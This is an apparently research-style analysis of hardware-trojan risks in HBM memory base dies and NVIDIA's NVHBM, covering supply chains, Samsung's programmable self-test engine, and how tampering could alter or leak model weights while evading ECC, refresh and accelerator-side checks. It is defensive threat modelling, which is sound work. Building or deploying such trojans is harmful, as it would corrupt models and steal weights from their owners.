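# Custom Logic in HBM Base Dies and Processing-in-Memory as Places for Hardware Trojans

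## HBM stacks, model weights and hardware trojans

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of memory chips placed beside a processor in the same package. The chips are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as electric charge and also serves as the main memory in ordinary computers. AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar processors that run large models, rely on HBM for its speed. While a model runs, HBM holds its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine the model's behaviour.

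At the bottom of each HBM stack is the base die, a chip that all data travelling between the memory chips and the accelerator pass through. Up to HBM3E, this chip did little besides pass signals and run tests. Since HBM4, makers can build it on a logic process, the kind used to make processors, and from HBM4E it can include circuits designed by or for a customer. Processing-in-memory (PIM) goes further and puts arithmetic units inside the DRAM chips. Both changes add circuitry close to the stored weights, and that circuitry could hide a hardware trojan, a malicious change made to a chip's circuit during design or manufacture. The owner of a model may therefore have to trust the memory maker in a new way.

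### The parts of a stack

An HBM stack has four, eight, twelve or sixteen memory chips, called core dies. Through-silicon vias (TSVs) connect the core dies to each other and to the base die. A TSV is an electrode that passes vertically through the chips (SK hynix, 2024), and a design can have thousands of them. SK hynix is one of the three main HBM makers, along with Samsung and Micron.

The stack and the accelerator sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring. An HBM3E stack needs more than 1,000 wires to the accelerator, packed more tightly than a circuit board or an ordinary package substrate can hold (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*). HBM4 doubles the data connection from 1,024 to 2,048 bits. A physical interface, or PHY, at each end of the interposer wiring sends and receives the electrical signals.

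The memory controller turns the accelerator's reads and writes into DRAM commands, puts them in an efficient order and keeps to the DRAM's timing rules. In current systems the whole controller is on the accelerator, according to *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026). The memory maker's chips therefore receive commands and return data, while the controller on another company's chip determines what they read and when.

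### The path of one weight

An 8-bit weight occupies eight DRAM cells in one row of a bank, which is a grid of millions of cells. When the accelerator reads the weight, the memory controller translates its address into a channel, a bank, a row and a column. The controller's commands then cross the interposer, pass through the base die and go up the TSVs to the core die that holds the weight.

The first command activates the row. This connects each cell in the row to a wire called a bitline, where amplifiers detect the small disturbance that the cell's charge causes (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*). The amplifiers then hold the contents of the entire row. A second command, the read, selects one column.

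*RoMe* (Nam, Baek et al., 2025) describes the rest of the route inside the stack. The bank delivers 32 bytes (256 bits) at a time, so the weight travels with the 31 bytes next to it. The 32 bytes move over the bank's data bus to a buffer that several banks share, then over a faster bus to the controller of the die's global bus, and then down the TSVs to the base die. The base die's PHY sends them across the interposer to the PHY on the accelerator. There the memory controller's error-correction logic checks them, and the weight ends up in a register. An arithmetic unit multiplies the weight by an activation, an intermediate value that the model computed from the user's input, and adds the product to a running sum.

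The core die keeps its copy throughout. The charge in the cells leaks, so the controller also issues a refresh command every 3.9 microseconds on average. Together, these commands restore each cell once in a fixed period, such as 32 milliseconds.

This route allows two kinds of tampering. A malicious circuit could overwrite memory cells, leaving a wrong weight in place until someone reloads the model. It could also change bits as they pass through the base die, in which case the stored copy stays intact and the next read may well return the right value. An owner who reads the weights back and compares them with the originals would probably find overwritten cells, but could easily miss a change that happens only on certain reads.

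### The base die up to HBM3E

*The Era of High Bandwidth Memory* (2016), by Tran, a marketing manager at SK hynix, divides the base die into three areas. One holds the PHY, another holds the TSVs, and the third holds test logic and a direct-access port that lets test equipment reach the memory without going through the accelerator. Samsung described the standard base die in much the same way ten years later. According to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), it has only basic data and test functions and is mostly passive routing.

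Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), reviewing Samsung's technical paper on HBM4 in *ISSCC 2026*, write that makers built the base die on the same DRAM process as the core dies up to HBM3E. Tom's Hardware also reports, in *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4*, that HBM3E base dies were made with DRAM technologies. However, ServeTheHome reported live from the Samsung talk that the base die was moving from an "older logic process", and SK hynix says only that it used proprietary technology. The DRAM account looks more reliable, since it also explains a limitation that Ahmad and colleagues describe. Transistors made on a DRAM process are larger and less efficient than those made on a logic process, which left little area and power for the HBM3E built-in self-test engine, the circuit that writes and reads test patterns to find faults. As a result, the engine could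 run only a small set of fixed patterns.

Even so, the old base die did more than "passive" suggests. Tran's slides show that the self-test engine can find faulty cells after assembly and replace them with spare rows, and that the stack can reroute a signal from a broken connection to a working one. These functions are legitimate and necessary, but they mean that stacks contained circuits able to write to the DRAM, and to redirect an address to different cells, long before HBM4. A logic process adds room for circuits that could select what to write and when.

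### A model with 70 billion weights

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights needs 70 GB to store them. Samsung's 12-high HBM4 stack holds 36 GB, so the weights span at least two stacks, and two would leave only 2 GB for everything else. Real systems have more stacks. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) lists eight per GPU for HBM3E and HBM4. *BOOST* (2026) gives 670 GB for the weights of the larger Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which would need at least 19 of the 36 GB stacks.

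Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weights stay in HBM, and the accelerator rereads them for each new token. For a dense model, which uses all its layers in full for every token, the accelerator reads nearly all 70 GB of weights at each step. The main exception is the table that converts tokens into numbers, from which it reads only the rows for the current tokens. A mixture-of-experts model requires less reading for a single token because it uses only a few of its sub-networks, called "experts".

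At 32 bytes per read, one step of the dense model takes about 2.2 billion reads. Weights make up 90% to 99% of memory traffic in typical workloads, by the estimate in *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), so memory speed sets the pace. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple upper bound for a single stream of text:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

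Samsung's stack delivers 3.3 TB per second, so two deliver 6.6 TB per second. Dividing that by the model's 70 GB gives about 94 tokens per second. At that rate, each base die passes its half of the model 94 times a second. Operators usually process many users' requests together, so one read of a weight serves the whole batch. A single altered read could therefore affect every answer in the batch.

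### What makes a circuit a trojan

Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy*, a standard classification, sorts trojans by characteristics including the stage at which they are inserted, what activates them and what they do. A trojan can be inserted during specification, design, fabrication, testing, or assembly and packaging. In HBM, different companies can carry out these steps. A trojan may always be active or may need a trigger. Internal triggers respond to elapsed time or a physical condition, and external triggers respond to user input or a signal from another component. The payload, the part that does the damage, can change the chip's function, leak information, degrade performance or deny service.

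Ordinary tests find so few trojans because of their triggers. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives the example of a circuit that responds to one out of 2ⁿ possible input combinations. If n is 64, test equipment that tries a billion random combinations per second would need almost 600 years on average to hit the right one. HBM makers test extensively, and Electronic Design's *When AI Meets HBM* lists tests of the base die on its wafer, of the DRAM dies before stacking, of the completed stack and of the finished package. But these tests look for defects, which tend to have visible effects under many conditions, so they are likely to miss a trojan whose rare trigger means it has visible effects under almost none. A chip will also pass if someone has written the malicious function into the specification, because the chip then does what the specification requires.

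Some related problems are not hardware trojans. Rowhammer, in which rapid accesses to one row of DRAM flip bits in neighboring rows, exploits the physics of a chip that has not been tampered with. Corrupting the weights before the owner loads them is an attack on software, and memory that works correctly will still store the corrupted weights.

Clements and Lao (2018) present *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* as the first work on the subject. They write that an untrusted foundry (a company that manufactures chips to others' designs) or an untrusted supplier of ready-made circuit blocks might insert a trojan. They add that a government might press a foundry or designer to tamper with products for overseas customers, so even a company with good intentions could be a threat.

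### Three harms

*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) applies the security goals of integrity, confidentiality and availability to AI accelerators. A trojan in memory could violate these goals by altering weights, leaking weights or denying service, respectively.

A standard base die has no network connection, so a trojan there would have to send stolen weights out through the accelerator or the test port. Either route probably needs help from outside the stack, such as malicious software on the accelerator or a person with physical access to the machine. The base die is still a useful place to steal weights, because all the weights stored in its stack pass through it at every step.

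Denial of service is easier to cause but harder to hide, because the operator will notice a stack that stops responding or slows down. The operator might still not find the cause. According to Patel and colleagues, HBM faults are already the leading cause of GPU failures, so sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary fault. The operator loses time and hardware but doesn't keep relying on a corrupted model.

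Altering weights is the most troubling harm here. The model keeps running and most of its answers look normal. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to a neural network's parameters changed its predictions dramatically, so a trojan might not need to alter many weights. Doing so would violate weight integrity, the property that the model computes with exactly the weights its owner loaded. Weight integrity doesn't guarantee that the whole computation is correct. HBM also holds the KV cache, the model's stored intermediate results for the text so far, and a trojan could corrupt the cache without changing any weights.

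### Questions for comparing designs

The risk from a particular memory chip depends on the answers to a few questions:

- Who specifies, designs, fabricates, stacks and tests it?
- What data could a malicious circuit in it observe?
- What could that circuit change?
- Which check outside the chip would notice?

For a standard HBM3E stack, the industry body JEDEC sets the interface standard and the memory maker does nearly everything else. *Speeding Down Memory Lane With Custom HBM*, a Semiconductor Engineering article from the supplier side of the industry, notes that the memory maker provides the entire stack, including the base die. A circuit in that base die could observe every command, address and piece of data entering or leaving its own stack, but nothing in the other stacks. In principle, it could also change any of those bits. The DRAM process would limit the circuit's complexity but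 would not rule out a small one.

Outside checks are thin. The error-correction logic in the accelerator's memory controller catches accidental bit errors by comparing data with extra check bits. Those check bits come through the same base die, and the codes involve no secret key, so a circuit that follows the same rules could produce check bits to match altered data. Inspection by the buyer isn't easy either. Olgun and colleagues tested 36 HBM2 chips and couldn't establish for certain who had made them. The chips carry that information, but the company that designed the surrounding board blocked access to the port that reveals it, and the board's manufacturer keeps the vendor's name secret under a non-disclosure agreement. (Samsung was the likely maker.)

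A trusted party is one whose misconduct could break a security property without the system's own checks catching it. By that definition, the maker of an HBM3E stack is already a trusted party for the integrity of model weights, though threat models have often left this out. Lee and colleagues report that some GPU designs count HBM inside the package as trusted, on the grounds that an attacker can't tap or tamper with the wires between the chips there. That argument is sensible for an outsider with a probe, but it doesn't cover the company that made the memory.

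## The HBM4 base dies that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron ship

With HBM3E, one company designed and built nearly the whole stack. For HBM4, all three memory makers describe the base die as a logic chip, with room for more circuits than before, and SK hynix no longer manufactures its own base die.

### Why base dies moved to logic processes

HBM4 has twice as many data connections to the accelerator as HBM3E, and each one runs faster. When Samsung (2026) announced the start of mass production in February, it gave a standard speed of 11.7 gigabits per second per pin, compared with a maximum of 9.6 for HBM3E. At the same voltage, the extra signalling would multiply the interface's power consumption by about 2.4, in a stack that sits right next to a hot processor.

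Samsung lowered the voltage. The supply for the data connections fell from 1.1 volts in HBM3E to 0.75 volts in HBM4, according to Ahmad and colleagues. The energy it takes to switch a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so each switch now costs a little under half as much:

(0.75 ÷ 1.1)² ≈ 0.46

At the lower voltage, twice as many wires running at 1.22 times the speed would use about 1.1 times the old power, compared with 2.4 times at the old voltage. This rough estimate leaves out receivers and clock circuits, but it explains why the voltage had to come down.

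DRAM processes are poorly suited to fast signalling at low voltage. Makers design them around cells that must hold their charge, and the transistors are flat, or "planar". Foundries have long used FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that the gate wraps on three sides. This gives the gate better control of the current, so the transistor switches quickly even at low voltage. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025), relaying a report in the Korean newspaper Digital Daily, says DRAM processes lagged in speed, signal integrity and power efficiency. Data must also cross the base die from the TSVs to the PHY through small amplifiers called repeaters. ServeTheHome reports that, in Samsung's figures, the repeaters' power and delay both fall with each newer logic process.

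The move to a logic process also freed area on the base die. A logic process has smaller transistors and more layers of metal wiring to connect them, so the same function takes less area. The base die can't shrink to match, though, because the core dies on top of it largely set its footprint. Samsung told the Hot Chips conference that it plans to use the free area in custom versions for jobs that the accelerator does today, starting with the memory controller. SK hynix wanted the extra room from the outset. When it announced its 2024 agreement with the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, it said that a logic process would let it pack additional functions into limited space.

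Standard HBM4 already uses some added circuits. Data from different core dies arrive with slightly different delays, and Samsung's stack corrects for this automatically after power-up. It measures the delay on a replica of the signal path, converts the result to a number and adjusts each channel to match. This correction alone raised the data rate from 7.8 to 9.4 gigabits per second per pin, according to Ahmad and colleagues. An investigator therefore can't treat every action a stack takes on its own as a sign of tampering.

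### Three supply chains

Samsung does every step in-house. Its foundry business makes the base die on a 4 nm process (the name of a process generation, not a measurement), its memory business makes the core dies, and it packages the chips itself. The two businesses tune the design and the process together. Ahmad and colleagues judge this the most expensive of the three approaches, even after the discount Samsung's foundry can give its own memory business.

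SK hynix made its own base dies up to HBM3E. For HBM4 it pairs its DRAM with a 12 nm base die from TSMC, according to DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration* (2026). SK hynix stacks the chips with its own moulding process, which TrendForce credits for the density of its 16-high HBM4 package. SK hynix's American subsidiary also has a team in San Jose that works directly with large US customers on base die design, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026), which cites the news site NewsPim.

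Sources disagree about which process Micron uses for its HBM4 base die. Digital Daily reported that Micron would stay with a DRAM process for HBM4 and use TSMC only for HBM4E, while Ahmad and colleagues refer to Micron's internal CMOS technology. Micron's statements to investors settle most of the disagreement. In Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra called the HBM4 part an "internally developed and manufactured advanced CMOS logic base die". Three months later, in Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), he again described it as in-house and added that TSMC would make the HBM4E base die, in standard and customised versions. TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026) reports that another Micron executive confirmed the TSMC plan in May 2026, with production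 to ramp up in 2027.

Micron makes its own base die for HBM4, and TSMC will make the one for HBM4E. The exact process for the HBM4 die is unclear. CMOS is the general technique of building circuits from complementary pairs of transistors, and the supporting circuits on an ordinary DRAM chip use it too. Micron's "CMOS logic" die could therefore come from a production line adapted from DRAM, in which case both accounts would be true. For trust, who makes the die matters more than the process, and according to Micron's statements, no outside foundry helps produce its HBM4 base die.

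| Step | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core dies for HBM4 | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
| Base-die design | Samsung | SK hynix, in cooperation with TSMC | Micron |
| Base-die fabrication | Samsung's foundry, 4 nm | TSMC, 12 nm class | Micron, in-house CMOS |
| Stacking | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
| Test of the finished stack | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
| Base die for standard HBM4E | Samsung's foundry, 4 nm (reported) | TSMC (3 nm reportedly under consideration) | TSMC (announced) |

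The memory maker's work normally ends with a tested stack. Micron explains in a technical brief on the older HBM2E that it ships a "known good stacked die" and that customers hire an assembly company to join it to their processor. One of the main methods is TSMC's CoWoS. TSMC can therefore handle an SK hynix base die twice, first as a bare chip before SK hynix stacks DRAM on it and later as part of the finished stack.

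These arrangements may not last, because logic base dies are expensive. Herald Economy's *SK하이닉스, 차세대 HBM ‘베이스 다이’ 인텔에도 맡긴다* (2026) reports that TSMC's HBM4 base die costs three to four times as much as one of SK hynix's core dies. In a 12-high stack, the base die would then account for 20% to 25% of the total cost of the dies. TrendForce relayed a similar industry estimate in 2025, that TSMC's dies could reach 20% of SK hynix's total HBM4 production cost.

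Herald Economy reported in the same article that SK hynix was considering Intel as a second foundry, starting with HBM4E. SK hynix denied that it was considering having Intel make HBM4E base dies. Shaik (2026) writes in *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies* that Samsung has reportedly agreed to have TSMC make those dies. A buyer who has vetted the companies that make one generation of a memory product can't assume that the same companies will make the next.

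### Samsung's programmable self-test engine

The test engine in Samsung's HBM4 base die is the clearest public example of what a logic process allows. Samsung presented the engine, called PMBIST (programmable memory built-in self-test), at the chip design conference ISSCC in February 2026.

This engine accepts test sequences that engineers write themselves, whereas HBM3E's engine used fixed patterns. It supports every row and column command in the JEDEC standard. Ahmad and colleagues write that it can issue these commands on any clock edge and at the interface's full speed, so it can reproduce a real accelerator's traffic.

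Engineers need this because some faults appear only under particular sequences of commands. For instance, two reads in quick succession may go to core dies at different heights in the stack, and the data take slightly different times to come back. The memory must keep a minimum interval between such reads, and a stack slightly out of tolerance may fail only when the reads come at exactly that interval. HBM4 has 32 independent channels, up from 16 in HBM3E, and taller stacks add further variation, so fixed patterns are unlikely to cover all the combinations that matter.

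Samsung's engineers use the engine during chip-on-wafer tests, when the chips are mounted on an uncut wafer, and again during system-in-package tests, after the stack and the accelerator have been packaged together. Chiang reports in *Samsung's HBM4 yield improves, 4nm PMBIST upgrade receives praise from Nvidia* that Nvidia has praised the upgrade.

A base die now on sale contains legitimate circuits, called PMBIST, that can open, read and write rows in the core dies without a command from the accelerator's memory controller. This matters for hardware trojans because it shows that circuits with such access can fit in a base die and run fast enough.

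An attacker might not be able to use the test engine to alter a model in a working data centre. During normal operation, the accelerator's controller tracks which rows are open and when each bank will be ready. Commands from a second source would make that record wrong and probably cause errors that an operator would notice. Memory tests also tend to overwrite the cells, so a careless run would erase weights en masse and crash the model. A designer who planned for these obstacles could overcome both, but there is no public evidence of anyone misusing an HBM test engine this way.

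A trojan that changes data on the way through the base die wouldn't need the PMBIST engine, because it doesn't have to issue DRAM commands. The engine may matter more as cover. HBM4 base dies normally contain a circuit that generates memory commands, so finding one during an inspection wouldn't by itself suggest a trojan.

### Who can reach the test circuits after assembly

Two routes into the stack's test circuits remain usable after assembly. One is the direct-access port, which already appeared in SK hynix's 2016 description of the base die. According to Synopsys, which sells chip-design software and ready-made circuit blocks, the memory maker can use this port to test and diagnose the cell array even after the stack has been packaged with a processor. Using it requires physical access to the package and a board that connects to the port's pins, so it suits the analysis of faulty parts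 better than covert work in a data centre.

The other route is a serial test port that follows IEEE 1500, a general standard for testing circuit blocks inside larger chips. Test equipment, or a circuit in the accelerator, shifts an instruction into the port one bit at a time and then reads the result from a serial output. HBM has had this port since its first generation. According to Cadence, another supplier of design software, the port's instructions can test and repair connections, set the memory's mode registers (which control how it operates), reset the memory and read its temperature. ASSET InterTech's *How 3D stacks are being tested today* adds that the IEEE 1500 architecture provides for built-in self-test and self-repair.

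The port runs far more slowly than the memory, but this is a weak safeguard because a self-test engine needs only an instruction from outside to run a test within the stack at its own speed.

The accelerator connects to the other end of this port. Innosilicon's *HBM4/3E Combo PHY & Controller*, a circuit block for companies that design accelerators, includes an IEEE 1500 port for direct access to the memory stack and an interface for setting the block's registers. In a design like this, any software that can set those registers could probably control the port. That would ordinarily be the accelerator maker's firmware, and possibly privileged software on the machine if the firmware permits it. A remote attacker would first have to gain that level of control over the accelerator, and could then change the weights without using the port.

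The owner of the weights may have less access than any of these parties, because a board's designer can block the port, as Olgun and colleagues found with their HBM2 chips.

Ahmad and colleagues don't say whether an IEEE 1500 instruction can start Samsung's new engine in a finished product, or whether Samsung disables the engine before sale. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are You Ready For HBM4?* points out that some defective parts barely pass the factory tests and then fail in use, and recommends testing HBM4 inside the running system so that operators can repair it before it breaks down. Operators who follow that advice need working test circuits in the data centre, which is a commercial reason to leave the engine available. A buyer would then want to know whether the engine can run while the memory holds live data, what authorises it to start, and who holds any key.

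### Whether the trust is new

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that better transistors change nothing important, because owners already had to trust the maker of an HBM3E stack. A maker that wanted to tamper with the weights could have done so years ago.

Micron and Samsung each still do everything for their own HBM4 up to the finished stack, although Samsung's foundry business now helps make the base die, which could once have stayed within its memory business. SK hynix sends its base die layout to TSMC for manufacture, so someone at TSMC could in principle change the circuit after SK hynix had finished the design. SK hynix could then sell a compromised stack without any dishonesty of its own. This is the untrusted foundry that Clements and Lao warned about in 2018, and SK hynix's HBM3E base die had no such party in its production.

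How much a base die made by TSMC adds to the owner's risk depends on who made the accelerator. TSMC and SK hynix are both key suppliers to Nvidia, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix, TSMC tie up to stay ahead of Samsung*, and TSMC manufactures Nvidia's main AI processors. A foundry that makes the processor could already tamper with the weights as the model uses them, so an owner who runs a model on an Nvidia processor made by TSMC has to trust TSMC whatever memory is beside it. Checks in the accelerator that could expose a dishonest memory maker give less protection against a foundry that made both chips, because the two chips are no longer independent. If a different foundry made the accelerator, TSMC is an additional company the owner has to trust.

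Outsourcing also lets a separate company check the foundry's work. SK hynix knows what design it sent to TSMC and has good reason to check the chips that come back, either with its own tests or by having a laboratory image some of them. Samsung and Micron can check their base dies too, but they would be checking their own work. An owner worried about a rogue employee at the foundry might prefer SK hynix's arrangement, while one worried about government pressure might prefer a single company because fewer governments may be involved.

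The effect of the added capacity on security is harder to judge. Older stacks already had room for a simple Trojan, because a circuit that flips one bit after detecting one rare pattern needs few transistors. Their limited space did make elaborate tampering harder, such as a circuit that recognises a particular model or picks out the weights whose alteration would do the most damage. Such a circuit needs storage and a good deal of comparison logic, and it has to keep up with the traffic. At 3.3 TB per second, a circuit that inspected everything passing through Samsung's base die would have to examine about 100 billion 32-byte blocks each second, or around 3 billion on each of the 32 channels. Logic built on a 4 nm process can do this with far less power and area than logic built on a DRAM process.

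Logic capacity will probably keep growing. Samsung plans a 2 nm base die for HBM5, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026). But even a large circuit in one base die would have access only to that stack's share of the weights, with no labels identifying them. It would have to infer the model's layout from addresses and data alone, or receive that information from outside.

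Programmable circuits also complicate review, which the sceptic's argument overlooks. A reviewer who has the design of a fixed-pattern test engine can work out everything it will ever do, but a programmable engine's behaviour depends on the instructions it receives, which may arrive years after the chip leaves the factory. Even if a reviewer confirmed that every transistor in Samsung's HBM4 base die matched the design, they would still need to know who can load a program into it.

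## NVIDIA's NVHBM and the move of the memory controller into the base die

In standard HBM4, the memory controller is on the accelerator. On 26 August 2026, NVIDIA announced NVHBM, its version of custom HBM, which puts NVIDIA's own memory controller in the base die and replaces the standard JEDEC interface with a private die-to-die link to the accelerator.

NVHBM is not yet in production. NVIDIA offers it to members of NVLink Fusion, a programme through which other companies connect their own accelerators to NVIDIA's networking and racks. NVIDIA also plans to use the same technology in future GPUs, but hasn't said which generation will be the first to have it.

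The JEDEC interface is wide and slow because it is a shared standard that lets one company make the stack and another design the accelerator. According to Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), the drawback of that standard in HBM4 is a bus of more than 2,000 signal pins, each running fairly slowly. When one company designs both ends, the link doesn't have to suit anyone else. NVIDIA's link is serialised, so it sends bits one after another at a higher rate over fewer wires.

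### Gains without a baseline

NVIDIA claims up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than standard HBM4E, 15% lower memory power and up to 25% more area for computing on the accelerator. In a separate technical post, NVIDIA says the interface and its supporting circuits occupy up to 67% less area. In that post it also puts the gain in computing area at up to 30%, and it doesn't explain the difference from the 25% figure.

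HBM4E was only at the sampling stage when NVIDIA made these comparisons. Samsung shipped its first samples in late May 2026 and SK hynix planned to follow around June, with volume shipments due in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* (2026). Counterpoint Research notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed a baseline for its figures, and treats only the 67% figure as checkable because it follows from the number of pins.

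NVIDIA hasn't published a wire count for the new link. If the count fell to about a third, in proportion to the area, each wire would have to carry nearly four times as much data to deliver 30% more bandwidth (1.3 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 3.9). That increase is demanding but plausible over the very short distance between two chips in a package.

The power claim is harder to assess. NVIDIA calculates that the saving would make room for up to 15,000 more accelerators in a 1-gigawatt data centre, if each accelerator uses 2,000 watts. Such a data centre could hold at most 500,000 of them, so the saving is about 3%, or 60 watts each. For 60 watts to be 15% of the memory's power, the memory must use about 400 watts, a fifth of the accelerator's total. These figures are consistent, but moving the controller into the stack also shifts the power it uses from the accelerator's budget to the memory's. NVIDIA doesn't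 say whether its 15% accounts for this shift.

NVIDIA puts the overall gain in performance per accelerator at 30%, the same as the gain in bandwidth alone. This is about what to expect for text generation, because memory speed limits it and extra arithmetic units would mostly be idle. Even half of these gains would give accelerator designers a strong reason to accept another company's memory controller.

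### What Amazon has agreed to

Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design group, was the only NVHBM partner that NVIDIA named at the launch. Counterpoint Research goes further and ties NVHBM to Trainium4, the next generation of Amazon's accelerator. So does StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack*, whose full headline puts Trainium4 "first in line".

NVIDIA's own wording is narrower. The company says that Annapurna will be the first to work on NVHBM and will support NVLink Fusion starting with Trainium4. A chip could use NVLink Fusion's networking with ordinary HBM, so support for NVLink Fusion doesn't imply that Trainium4 will have NVHBM. Nafea Bshara, the Annapurna vice president whom NVIDIA quotes, spoke only of benefits to "future AWS infrastructure designs". TechRadar also concluded that Amazon hasn't said which chip will use the memory.

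The timing gives some reason to doubt that Trainium4 will use NVHBM. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said on 1 December 2026 that he expected Trainium4 servers to start reaching production in the second half of 2027 (Haranas, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, 2026). He promised five times the memory bandwidth and twice the capacity of Trainium3, but did not attribute either to NVHBM. Standard HBM4E should reach volume production only in 2027, and NVHBM may arrive well after that, according to TechRadar. A later Trainium chip therefore looks at least as likely to use it.

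NVHBM may also reach customers through companies other than Amazon. Five days after the announcement, the chip designer MediaTek adopted NVLink Fusion and said it would offer the platform to companies for which it designs accelerators. According to Counterpoint Research, the deal came with $3.5 billion from NVIDIA. A company that buys its accelerator design from MediaTek could therefore have NVIDIA's controller in its memory without dealing with NVIDIA directly.

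### The companies behind one stack

According to Counterpoint Research, NVIDIA designs the controller, the interface and the link protocol, and the memory makers build to that design. NVIDIA describes the work as more collaborative, with a base die "designed and validated with leading memory vendors".

Some sharing is hard to avoid, because the base die must connect to the core dies above it. Patel and colleagues note that the TSV layout is proprietary and one of the main differences between the makers' products. Unless NVIDIA persuades all the makers to adopt one layout, the part of the base die that faces the DRAM probably differs from maker to maker. NVHBM would then be a family of chips with a common controller, and inspecting one maker's version wouldn't rule out Trojans in the others.

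The evidence on who fabricates the base die comes from a single newspaper report. The Seoul Economic Daily wrote in October that NVIDIA had asked Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to use TSMC's 3 nm process for the base dies and sixth-generation DRAM technology for the core dies. According to the Reuters summary in Business Standard's *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026), Samsung accepted after an internal review. It reportedly plans to keep making its own base dies for standard HBM and for other customers' custom products. According to 郑's *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM?* (2026), Samsung would not confirm the report, telling a Chinese business newspaper that it doesn't comment on matters involving customers.

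The Taiwanese commentary *NVIDIA輝達NVHBM系列 2* (陳, 2026) describes a physical route for NVHBM like that of SK hynix's standard HBM4, in which the base die goes from TSMC to SK hynix for stacking and testing, and the stack then returns to TSMC for packaging with the accelerator.

| Step | Company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the controller and link | NVIDIA | Announced |
| Design of the part facing the DRAM | Probably each memory maker, with NVIDIA | Inferred |
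| Base-die fabrication | TSMC, 3 nm | Reported, unconfirmed |
| Core dies | Several memory makers, which NVIDIA hasn't named | Announced |
| Stacking and stack test | The memory makers | Unconfirmed commentary, in line with current practice |
| Packaging with the accelerator | TSMC | Unconfirmed commentary |
| Accelerator | Annapurna Labs first, then other NVLink Fusion members | Partnership announced, chip not named |

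Even this list may change during production. The Seoul Economic Daily's source said that Samsung was assessing whether its foundry could make NVHBM base dies if demand exceeded TSMC's capacity. Two foundries would then make what customers regard as the same part, and an owner of model weights would have to ask for manufacturing records to learn which foundry made the base die in a particular stack.

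### What moves with the controller

NVIDIA hasn't published a list of what its controller does in the base die, but address mapping, scheduling and refresh almost certainly move there, since DRAM can't work without them. The accelerator would send a request and receive the data over the private link, but could not observe the DRAM commands issued in between.

Address mapping affects what a malicious circuit could extract. On a standard stack, the accelerator's controller scatters neighbouring data across channels and banks so that many banks can work at once. A circuit in the base die receives only the scattered requests, and would have to undo the mapping to identify which blocks belong to the same part of a model. In NVHBM, requests probably reach the base die before the scattering, which would make the model's structure easier to recognise. This advantage is limited because the accelerator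 still spreads the weights over several stacks, and its designer could have it scramble the addresses before sending them.

In standard HBM4, the accelerator schedules commands and keeps the record of open rows, so stray commands from the base die would cause errors. NVHBM removes this obstacle to an attack by moving the scheduler and the record into the base die. A malicious circuit inside the controller could then make extra accesses and keep the record correct. The accelerator could detect at most a short delay, and memory delays already vary because of queues and refreshes.

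Refresh also becomes invisible from outside the stack. If a controller refreshed some rows too rarely, their stored bits would decay, and the damage would look like weak cells, a common fault with no malicious cause. On a standard stack, an accelerator designer that suspects this can at least check its own controller's refresh commands, but an NVHBM customer would have to rely on NVIDIA or the memory maker to do so.

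A memory controller on the accelerator has the same control over the data as one in the base die, and researchers have already published a memory-controller trojan. The move matters because the base die also contains the only path to the DRAM, so no second company's chip can observe the traffic between the controller and the DRAM.

### Where the error checks are computed

In current systems, the accelerator's memory controller also handles error correction. It computes check bits when it writes data, stores them with the data, and tests whether the two still match when it reads the data back. TweakTown's *Rambus details HBM4 memory controller* lists error correction and error scrubbing among the features of an HBM4 controller from Rambus, which sells memory interface designs. In error scrubbing, a controller reads through memory in the background and corrects errors before they accumulate.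 Moving a controller like this into the base die would move its checks there too.

Neither NVIDIA's announcement nor its technical post mentions error correction, so where NVHBM checks for errors is an inference. NVIDIA could leave a check on the accelerator, which would compute its own check bits, send them with the data and test both when they returned. But that would take up wires, storage and accelerator area, and saving area is one of the main reasons for NVHBM. It seems more likely that most of the checking happens in the base die.

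In that case the checks would no longer test the base die from outside. The controller would confirm that the data from the DRAM were intact, but a malicious circuit could alter them afterwards. The link to the accelerator would need its own check against transmission errors, but the base die would compute that check too. The accelerator could then verify that it had received what the base die sent, but not that this matched what it had originally stored.

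Losing the check on the accelerator matters less if the attacker is careful, because a circuit in a standard stack can already forge matching check bits. If a careless attacker's trojan changed data without correctly updating the check bits, the accelerator, which is another company's chip, would record a rise in memory errors, and an operator might investigate. With the controller in the base die, the error log would probably come from there too, so an investigator would be relying on records from the suspect chip.

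An accelerator designer who adopts NVHBM could add a stronger check, with a secret key, on its own side of the link. The check would need a separate circuit, because the designer would no longer have its own memory controller to extend.

### Repair that replaces data by address

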